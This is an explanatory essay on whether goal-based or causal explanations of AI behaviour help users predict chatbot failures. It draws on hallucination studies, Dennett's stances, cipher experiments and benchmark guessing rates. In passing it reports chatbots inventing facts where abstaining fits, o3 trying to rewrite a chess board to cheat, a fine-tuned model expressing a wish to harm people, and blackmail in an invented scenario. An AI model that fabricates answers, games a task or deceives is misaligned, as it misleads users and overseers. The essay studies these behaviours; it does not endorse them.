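# Do purpose-based or causal explanations of AI behaviour help users predict where a system fails?

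## Two kinds of explanation and the question they raise

People explain the behaviour of AI systems in two broad ways. A purpose-based explanation cites a goal, function or intention. A causal explanation cites what produced the behaviour, either how developers trained the system or how it works internally. Developers, journalists and teachers offer both kinds, partly so that users will know what to expect. However, few researchers have directly tested whether either kind helps ordinary users predict a system's mistakes.

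A chatbot asked for the title of a little-known researcher's doctoral dissertation may give the right title, admit that it does not know, or invent one. An invented title looks just like a real one, so the user has to guess whether the reply is right. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, without web search, and reported the replies in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, and the three replies gave three different years. Every title and year was wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

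OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the same work, points out that an uncertain model can abstain instead of inventing an answer, and models differ in how often they abstain. A user who expects a wrong answer to every obscure question will therefore often be mistaken.

Suppose the chatbot invents a title. A purpose-based explanation might be: "The chatbot wants to be helpful. It did not know the real title the user asked for, so it made one up rather than leave the user with nothing."

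A training-based explanation of the same reply might be: "The chatbot learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If that text mentions a title only once or never, it has no pattern from which the chatbot could work out the title. Developers then compared models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for 'I don't know', so guessing scored better than abstaining."

The two accounts can both be true, but they lead users to expect different failures. Someone who has heard only about the wish to help might expect the model to make up an answer whenever a person plainly wants one. The account based on training text gives users reason to worry about questions on dissertations and birthdays, but much less about the capital of France. This second expectation is better here. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes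 hallucinations* that models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear repeatedly in the training text.

### Dennett's three stances

Discussions of such explanations usually start with a distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a thing will do. He restated them with more everyday examples in *True Believers* (1981).

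Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she foresees what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. The method always works in principle, but for a computer it is hopeless in practice because nobody could keep track of all the relevant variables.

Taking the design stance means predicting what a thing will do from its function, without considering what it is made of. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at it, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. They assume that the clock has a certain design and will work as designed. If the clock is filled with liquid helium, to use Dennett's example, only the physical stance is useful for predicting what it will do.

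The intentional stance goes further and treats the object as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's example in 1971 was a chess computer. The best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent did better to look for the strongest move and expect the machine to play it. The opponent assumes that the machine is working and well designed, so the intentional stance gives little warning of malfunction.

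Dennett treated the choice between stances as practical. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing its hardware. In 1971 he left aside whether the machine really has beliefs. In 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. A user deciding whether to trust a dissertation title does not need to settle whether the system has beliefs.

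People often take the intentional stance when they talk about gadgets. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", and considers such remarks harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because people do tell them to try harder. There is also a positive case for the intentional stance. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) observes that knowing a toaster's function is enough to predict and explain what it does, but a general-purpose machine that stands in for people can do so many things that the design stance becomes unmanageable in everyday use.

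The obscure question shows how much the prediction then depends on the goal the user picks. Taken at face value, the intentional stance predicts that a rational assistant that wants to help will admit it does not have the title, but all three chatbots did something else. A user can explain this by assuming the chatbot had a different desire, such as the desire not to disappoint. But this is much easier after seeing the answer than before, so an explanation that fits one failure may not help the user predict the next.

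### Three senses of "purpose"

"Purpose" can mean at least three things, and studies often conflate them. It can mean what the designers built the system for, a goal that an observer attributes to the system itself, or the training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the system to increase or reduce.

Research on automation has long distinguished the designers' purpose from the goals people attribute to a system. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that draws on studies of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, Lee and See argued that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. People may still credit a machine with motives, they wrote, particularly once it has human characteristics such as speech. An explanation that credits the system itself with beliefs and goals is called intentional. "The chatbot wanted to please you" is both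 purpose-based and intentional, while "This chatbot is for answering questions" is only purpose-based.

An explanation that cites the training objective is causal, although writers often describe the objective in terms of purpose. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces the strengths and weaknesses of language models to the problem they are trained to solve, predicting the next word, and calls this a "teleological perspective", from the Greek word for an end or goal. But the explanation is causal because it cites how the models came about, including the training task, the training text and the architecture of the network.

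These senses can lead to opposite predictions. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI says it prefers a correct answer to no answer, and no answer to a wrong one. Someone reasoning from the designers' purpose would therefore expect a chatbot that doesn't know the dissertation title to say so. But most of the popular tests the researchers examined give no more credit for abstaining than for a mistake, and developers choose between models partly on such scores, so the behaviour rewarded in training and selection suggests that the chatbot will guess. If an experimenter tells participants that "the system's goal is to give accurate answers", some will take this as a statement about the company, some about the chatbot's wishes and some about its training, and the experimenter will not be able to tell from the results which interpretation they used.

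A single sentence can also mix the two kinds of explanation. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam, and in the 2025 paper they write that models are always in "test-taking" mode. The account is training-based because it rests on scoring rules, but it also suggests somebody trying to get a good mark. There is a reasonable argument for inferring goals from training in this way. Dennett reasoned that if natural selection had shaped the creatures of a distant planet, an observer could work out roughly what goals to ascribe to them from what they needed to survive. Selection by test score might similarly justify saying that a model "behaves as if it wanted a high score". Still, an experimenter who used the student analogy as the causal explanation would be testing a mixture of the two kinds.

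### How a system came about and how it works

There are also two kinds of causal explanation. A training-based explanation cites the data, objective and feedback that shaped the system. A mechanistic explanation cites the parts and steps inside the system that turn a particular input into an output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives both kinds of explanation for invented answers. It briefly explains that training rewards guessing, because a model must always propose a next word. It also gives a mechanistic account, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time. The researchers found a circuit, active by default, that makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" signal suppresses that circuit and the model answers. For an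 unknown name, Michael Batkin, the signal stays inactive and the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched the signal on artificially, the model claimed, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also activate wrongly without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

A user could form a more specific expectation from this explanation than from the one about training. A question about a researcher's dissertation is risky when the model has seen the researcher's name often enough to recognise it but has never seen the dissertation. A question about a completely unknown researcher may be safer. This is useful to users if it holds for other models, which a study of one model cannot show.

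Mechanistic explanations are also hard to obtain. Anthropic estimated that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and that even then the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A user also cannot get a mechanistic explanation just by asking the chatbot. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but it had actually used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out the last digit.

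### What trust in a machine rests on

An explanation affects a user's behaviour through several intermediate steps, whose names are easy to confuse. A mental model is the user's picture of how the system behaves, which shapes what they expect it to do. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define as the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. A user who copies a title from the chatbot into a bibliography is relying on it, whatever they feel about it.

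Over-reliance means acting on a system's output when it is wrong. Lee and See open their review with examples that include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite error, rejecting automatic controllers and so losing much of their benefit. Calibrated trust avoids both errors because it matches how reliable the system is, both overall and on each task. For example, a user with calibrated trust in a chatbot readily believes what it says about capitals but checks what it says about dissertations.

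Lee and See sort the information on which trust can rest into three kinds:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its record of reliability.
- Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended.

The scheme fits the two kinds of explanation fairly well. Purpose means the designers' purpose, and process covers mechanistic explanations. Training-based explanations have no obvious place, understandably, since autopilots and plant controllers mostly followed rules that engineers had written. Performance is not an explanation, because a record such as "This chatbot got four in ten dissertation titles right" gives no reason for the result. Such a record may still be exactly what the user needs, so anyone who claims that an explanation helps has to consider whether a plain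 record would have helped more.

People also infer how a machine works from watching it, and how well it will perform from knowing its purpose. They can make the second inference with little evidence of performance. Lee and See cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who had a written description of the automation's purpose trusted it highly on that basis from the start, when they had seen little of its performance. This finding is about how much the operators trusted the machine, and doesn't show whether they could predict when it would fail.

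### Failure prediction and calibrated trust

That gap divides the subject into two questions. The first is whether an explanation improves failure prediction, which is a user's ability to tell, before seeing the answer, whether the system will get a given task wrong. The second is whether it improves calibrated trust.

*Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* describes a common working belief in AI that people need a causal explanation of a system's output, both to decide how far to believe it and to diagnose its failures. The philosopher Marta Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, argued that neither intentional nor mechanistic explanations should be used in every case. But she was concerned with scientific understanding, and an explanation that helps a scientist may not tell a layperson which answers to check.

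A user may get better at predicting failures while trusting and relying on the system much as before. Someone who can say that chatbots invent obscure titles may still be persuaded by a fluent, specific reply. Lee and See argue that feeling influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling, and that supplying information will not by itself produce appropriate trust. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as response speed and photographs of the organisation. Reliance also depends on more than trust. A student with ten minutes left before a deadline may paste in a title from a chatbot even though she half expects it to be false.

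The reverse can happen too. Suppose a chatbot answers 40 out of 100 obscure questions correctly, and a user believes nearly everything it says. Any explanation that makes her warier, whatever its content, will bring her trust closer to the right level. If she ends up giving each answer a 40 per cent chance of being right, her trust is correct on average, but it does not vary from task to task as the chatbot's reliability does. An experiment that measured only her average trust would count this as a success, even though she cannot tell which answers to believe and will reject good ones along with the bad.

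## Predicting an AI from its purposes

To decide which answers to check, a user needs predictions about particular tasks. An intentional explanation can supply them if the user reasons from the system's goals to its behaviour, much as people do with one another. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Attribute a goal to the system, or several goals in order of importance.
2. Attribute beliefs to it, meaning the information, true or false, that it probably has about its situation.
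3. Assume that it will act sensibly on those beliefs to reach the goal.
4. Work out the most sensible action and expect the system to take it.

Dennett described how an opponent can predict a chess computer's moves from its goals and information. Its goals include checkmate and winning pieces. Its information includes the position on the board and perhaps the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. He called such predictions "very precarious". The opponent may be wrong about the goals or the information, the goals may not single out one best move, or the opponent may play too badly to find it.

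A chess program's goal is easy to identify because the rules define winning, but a chatbot has no such rules. If it doesn't know the title of an obscure dissertation, users who assume its goal is to tell the truth would predict that it will admit this, while users who assume its goal is to give them an answer would predict that it will invent a title.

Watching a chatbot may not show whether it aims to please users or to tell the truth. Either goal would lead it to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so months of easy questions will not distinguish them. The two goals can lead to different answers only when the chatbot doesn't know the correct one. Even then, a false answer could come from either goal, because a chatbot that wants to please might have made it up and a truthful one might have mistakenly believed it.

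### Why the method is attractive

Predicting a system's behaviour from its purposes requires little knowledge of how it works. Dennett pointed out that someone who sees a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another knows which way the mouse will go, without having read any maze experiments. The method also carries over to new cases. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say 35, and he expected the same of any Martians he could talk to. He didn't need to know how either group does multiplication. This makes the method useful to someone who gives a chatbot a request that nobody has tested.

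Language models give a further reason for optimism that chess computers did not. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argued in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, that a user of an AI assistant is mostly dealing with a character. A model learns to simulate many characters in the first phase of training, because it needs to do so to predict text. For example, to predict the next words of a story about two rivals for a job, it has to keep track of what each wants and believes. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They accept that attributing beliefs and goals to the network itself is doubtful, but think that attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as attributing them to a character in a novel.

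Marks and colleagues' best evidence is the odd way that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Nothing technical connects the two, but a person who slips security holes into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, and writing it on request is no sign of malice. Asking "what sort of person would do this?" accounts for both results. However, Marks and colleagues were explaining results that other researchers had already published, which is easier than forecasting them.

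The persona argument goes further than Dennett did. He described the anthropomorphism of his method as "conceptually innocent" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from people to other systems, and none of their foibles. The persona argument also carries over preferences, moods and personality traits, so a user can make many more predictions from it but can also be wrong in more ways.

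### How people generalise from a purpose

A purpose-based explanation can help people with new tasks only if they use it when thinking about those tasks. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) tested this in *Explanation and inference* with invented plants, animals and artefacts. In one example, participants learned that a plant called the narp has speckles caused by the XP2 gene, and that the speckles attract butterflies, which help with pollination. They then read about two other speckled plants. Tomas have the same gene, but their speckles serve as camouflage. Laks have a different gene, but their speckles attract butterflies. Participants then learned a new fact about narps, for example that their speckles are very dense, and rated on a nine-point scale how likely it was to be true of tomas and laks too.

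In the first experiment, 252 people recruited online explained in their own words why the plant, animal or artefact had its feature. More people mentioned a function (193) than a mechanism (91), and some mentioned both. Those who mentioned a function rated items that shared the function about 0.9 of a point higher. Mentioning a mechanism made no significant difference to the ratings of items that shared the mechanism.

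These people chose their own explanations, so their views about generalising might have shaped the explanation rather than resulted from it. Lombrozo and Gwynne therefore supplied the explanations in their second experiment, with 484 people. Everybody learned both facts about narps, but one group then read that narps have speckles "to attract butterflies" and the other that they have them "because of the XP2 gene". Items with a shared function received an average rating of 6.07 after the functional explanation and 5.69 after the mechanistic one. For items with a shared mechanism, the averages were 5.57 and 5.67, too close to count as a difference. When participants later explained new items themselves, those who had read mechanistic explanations rated shared-mechanism items slightly higher than the other group did (5.71 against 5.46), but this result was borderline.

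One sentence changed what people carried over to a new case, even though it added no new information. The change was small, and mechanisms may have had a weaker effect because of the materials, since Lombrozo and Gwynne suggested that people may have understood pollination better than fictional genes. *When and how children use explanations to guide generalizations* (2022) reported a related result in 108 children aged four to seven, who were more likely to extend a property to a new object when it shared the feature cited in the explanation. The older children seemed to account for most of the effect.

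By analogy, a user who hears that a chatbot invented a title to satisfy the person asking may expect it to invent things whenever someone wants a satisfying answer. Lombrozo and Gwynne's experiments cannot show whether such expectations would be accurate, because they did not involve AI and their questions about the speckles of tomas and laks had no correct answers. The experiments measured only which way people generalised.

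### What past behaviour reveals about the next choice

Suppose the user somehow gets the goal right. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far someone could then predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, answered with mathematical proofs, starting from assumptions that are generous to the observer:

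- The agent acts on a world model, an internal picture of what causes what.
- In the old environment, this picture gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision open to the agent. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent "grounded".
- The agent always makes the decision that it expects to score highest.
- The observer knows what the score is and can see it.

Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B so that as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery. In the old environment, 40 of every 100 patients have blood pressure at a certain level. A cures 20 of these patients and B cures all 40. Among the other 60, each treatment cures 20. B therefore cures 60 patients and A cures 40, so the AI chooses B.

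A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. The old results still hold for the 40 patients who would have been at that level anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond to either treatment at that level, so any number of them might recover.

| | The 40 already at the level | The 60 moved there by the drug | All 100 |
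|---|---|---|---|
| Recover on A | 20 | 0 to 60 | 20 to 80 |
| Recover on B | 40 | 0 to 60 | 40 to 100 |

The AI's past choices do not reveal what it expects to happen to those 60 patients. It may expect B to cure 80 patients and A only 20, in which case it will stay with B. It may equally expect A to cure 80 and B only 40, and switch to A. Bellot and colleagues constructed both world models and showed that they fit everything the observer has seen. The advantage the AI expects from B, measured as a difference in the proportion of patients cured, could be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

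The general rule is that the observer can rule out A only if the worst case for B beats the best case for A. With two treatments and no other information about the patients, this means:

P(recovers on B, at the level) > P(recovers on A, at the level) + P(not at the level)

The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If 80 of the 100 patients had been at the level from the start, with the same recovery rates, B would cure at least 80 and A at most 60, and the observer could be certain of B. Behaviour in the old environment is therefore a good guide to behaviour in a new one that resembles it.

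A poor guess about the AI's world model can have serious consequences. In the example, the first model is the true one, so B would cure 80 patients on the second drug and A only 20. An AI with the second model would have chosen the best treatment throughout the old environment but would choose A in the new one. The observer would have had no warning of this failure, even knowing the AI's goal exactly.

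Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. If the AI pursues a measure of health that agrees with real recovery at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient recovers, the expected advantage of B could be as low as −0.64 and that of A as low as −0.82. An observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from its past behaviour if they don't know how its measure relates to recovery, or if they know that something affecting blood pressure has changed but not what.

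Evidence from several environments narrows the range, and knowing which variables influence which can narrow it too. That knowledge is causal, so the theorems give some support to combining purpose-based and causal explanations. However, the theorems describe what an ideal observer can deduce. A real user may do worse, or may do better by knowing something about the system besides its behaviour. No one knows how closely a chatbot meets the theorems' assumptions.

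### Why purposes tend to predict success

A user who assumes that a system wants to give correct answers and acts sensibly will usually expect correct answers. To predict a failure from purposes, the user has to attribute to the system either a false belief or a goal that conflicts with their own. Dennett's method has this limitation because it assumes that the system works and is well designed. Predictions from goals therefore fail when the design is poor or when a part breaks, and only the physical stance can foresee a broken part.

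When a chatbot invents a dissertation title, the cause is poor design, not a broken part. The network is doing what its training shaped it to do, so a user needs to know something about the design to predict the failure.

Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first adjust the information or goals they attributed to the system, and question its rationality only later. A user who expected honesty and got an invented title might conclude that the chatbot misremembered, and still see it as a sensible agent. As more flaws come to light, the adjustments become unwieldy, and people eventually stop assuming the system is rational and rely on known patterns of response, such as "It makes up the titles of obscure dissertations." A user who relies on that pattern can predict the failure without attributing a goal to the chatbot.

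The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Dennett had made everyday psychology stricter than it is. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands a customer the wrong change. The customer naturally assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. People can attribute a goal and a weakness together, and a user could do the same with a chatbot: "It is trying to give the right title, but it is bad at obscure facts."

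This correction is fair, and with it we can predict failures from a system's purpose. But the useful half of that sentence is about obscure facts, and we can't learn that half from the goal. Stich also noted that people handle familiar mistakes best. When someone makes an error we can't imagine making ourselves, we begin to suspect unusual beliefs or motives.

Chatbots make many such errors. Marks and colleagues mention models that were good at advanced mathematics but claimed 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter R in "strawberry". They compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. Marks and colleagues think the chatbots' strange mistakes are mostly of the second kind, in which the network is trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant but lacks the ability.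 On this view, users can predict from the character what the assistant will attempt, but whether it succeeds depends on the network's abilities. This defends the persona argument against these examples, but it also limits the argument's use for predicting failures, because two assistants with the same character could fail on quite different tasks. Users who rely instead on their own sense of what is difficult risk human projection.

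### The objection from ape language

Attributing goals to an AI system can also make an ordinary mistake look deliberate. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025), raises this concern about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers lived closely with their animals and collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied videotapes of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

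In a study of whether AI agents cheat against a strong chess program, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, because the agent might have been trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it might simply have played a bad move. They accept that one model, o3, did try to cheat, since it attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But whether an unexpected move is a trick or a blunder matters a great deal for predicting failures, because a user would expect more tricks when the agent has a reason to deceive and more blunders in difficult positions.

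Their deeper objection is that a language model has no single identity that could hold beliefs and goals. They write that an actor can play a gangster who kneecaps his rivals, but this reveals little about the actor's own desires and does not predict what the actor will do outside the fiction. Similarly, a model that blackmails somebody in an invented scenario may be playing the part the scenario suggests.

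For Dennett, successful predictions would be enough to justify describing an AI in terms of its purposes. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree, since they allow that a reasonable description can include words for mental states. The persona argument is a better reply because it holds even if the AI is like an actor playing a role. Someone who wants to predict what Hamlet will do next should study the character rather than the actor, and the same applies to most chatbot users because they only ever meet one character.

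Some evidence suggests that this character is stable. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks. The model could be asked a question about dice, which it had tended to favour in earlier tests, or asked to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote the result that led to the dice question 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the test, whereas the same model before its assistant training typically gave the two results about equally often. The Assistant's preferences thus affected the text even when the model was writing the user's lines. Other research that they cite found that emotional conversations can make a model depart from its usual character, so the case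 for stability is weaker in those conversations.

Even if an AI has a stable character, explanations based on its purposes should still be compared with more mundane ones, as Summerfield and colleagues rightly insist. When researchers asked DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, it invented a different one each time. This counts against the claim that chatbots invent facts because they want to please, since the way to please the researchers was to abstain. A defender of the intentional explanation could say that DeepSeek believed it knew the birthday, but then it is hard to see why its answers differed.

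## Predicting an AI from how it was trained and how it works

DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Kalai. Its training text has no pattern linking a little-known person to a particular day, so many dates remain about equally likely, and asking again can produce a different one. Someone who reasoned this way in advance would have predicted the failure, and would also have expected the right answer for Einstein, whose birthday appears in the text many times.

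A user can predict failures from a causal explanation by working out which inputs the system would handle badly, given how it was trained or how it works. This doesn't require guessing the system's goals. But the user needs to know the right cause and draw the right conclusion from it, and people can get either step wrong.

### Ciphers that GPT-4 could and could not read

In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues at Princeton used this method to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would make mistakes, then tested the predictions on eleven tasks. "Autoregression" here means predicting each word from the words before it. Because these neural networks had learned statistical patterns from internet text, the researchers expected them to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They also expected better results when the correct answer was a likely piece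 of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input was.

The prediction about likely answers is surprising for a task with only one correct answer, such as decoding a message. The researchers derived it from Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises:

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text, regardless of the message. Only one answer fits the message exactly, so a perfect estimate of the first term would identify it. Because a neural network estimates that term imperfectly, several candidates remain plausible, and the second term favours whichever reads most like ordinary English.

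Shift ciphers gave the clearest results. A shift cipher replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?" Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common online because 1 is the natural first example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13 to hide spoilers. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. GPT-4 correctly decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and under 3 per cent with each of the remaining shifts. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

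GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how likely the answer was. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences from a news site. When the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order, it decoded 13 per cent.

A comparison of sorting tasks suggests that rare tasks are not simply harder. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time and in reverse alphabetical order 32 per cent of the time. A large sample of web text contained about 150 mentions of alphabetical order for every mention of the reverse. Ascending and descending order for numbers are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent on those, so sorting backwards was not in itself the difficulty.

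GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which did not fit the prediction because 13 was by far the most common shift in the web sample. The researchers suggested that GPT-4's training text might differ from their sample. That is plausible, but anyone who cannot inspect the training data can easily explain away a wrong prediction this way.

McCoy and colleagues compare their teleological approach with explaining an animal's abilities by what it needs them for. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends less on stored seeds. For a language model, the training objective takes the place of such needs, and failures are likely where that objective differs from what the user wants. The researchers compare such failures to human back pain, which biologists have attributed partly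 to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Knowing that a person wants to walk upright would not help predict the pain.

### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through a problem step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a preview version some of the same tasks and found that its accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. On shift ciphers, accuracy ranged from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely.

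The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared in o1. GPT-4 had scored 76 per cent when asked to form a word from the first letters of other words and 3 per cent when asked to use the second letters. o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent on the same tasks. A user who expected failure on every second-letter task would have been right 97 per cent of the time with GPT-4 but only 0.1 per cent of the time with o1.

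A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also generated far more hidden reasoning text when a task used the second letters of words than when it used the first letters, even though its scores were nearly equal, so rare tasks could still be harder for o1 even when it got them right.

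The original paper claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot do them. That claim held up fairly well for o1. But a user deciding whether to check an answer also needs to know at what level of difficulty the model starts to make mistakes, and that requires information about its performance.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete analysis must consider every way developers have optimised a system. The 2023 paper had left out instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests. For o1, OpenAI had published only a general description of the training, so outsiders could not fully carry out even the first step of the method. Both sets of scores are now out of date. The method is still usable, but each new stage of training can change where the errors occur.

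### Why guessing pays

For the obscure question, Kalai and colleagues give one explanation for each of two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues proved that even a model trained only on true statements would generally make some false ones.

Their argument compares producing statements with judging them. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of false ones and uses the model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also be giving substantial probability to falsehoods, and so it will produce them. Leaving out some usually small corrections, the relation is:

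error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them

If a person never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance at telling their true birthday from a false one, so its error rate in judging dates is about 50%. Its error rate in producing the birthday is therefore close to 100%.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such errors will be. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen.

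None of this explains why the chatbot doesn't just say "I don't know". That depends on the second stage, in which developers refine the model and compare it with others on tests. Suppose the chatbot's best candidate for a dissertation title has a probability p of being right. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the expected score for guessing is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

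Abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses will score about 10 points more than one that always abstains, but it will also give about 3,640 wrong birthdays.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t.

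| Confidence threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if 40% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every row, so a model that is 40 per cent sure should guess under the usual rule and abstain under the other three.

Kalai and colleagues think a finished product can avoid inventing answers. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. How often a chatbot guesses therefore depends on what its developers do after pretraining, which may vary between developers.

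### How often current models guess

Measurements from late 2026 show very large differences. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or declined to answer.

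In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the setting at which the model does the most reasoning, and 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. In November it reported 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its current results page, gives 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

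The general training story is the same for all of these models: they learned from huge bodies of text, and their developers compete on tests. But on questions like these, a user who learned from this story to expect a chatbot to invent an answer when it doesn't know one would be right about six times in ten for Astra and about once in 25 for Argon. Even a detailed account of one model's training might not be enough, because settings matter too. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4 per cent at medium effort, against the 11 per cent reported earlier at high effort. If the two figures are comparable, training cannot explain the difference, since both settings use the same model.

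A model with a high guessing rate can also be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79 per cent. Its net score, which appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. This implies that it answers about 12 per cent of all questions wrongly and gives partial answers to or abstains from about 9 per cent. It therefore guesses on more than half of the questions it does not answer correctly (12 of the 21 per cent), but there are few such questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest guessing rates, 8 per cent, so a user who knew only the guessing rates might wrongly trust it more than Claude Fable 5.2.

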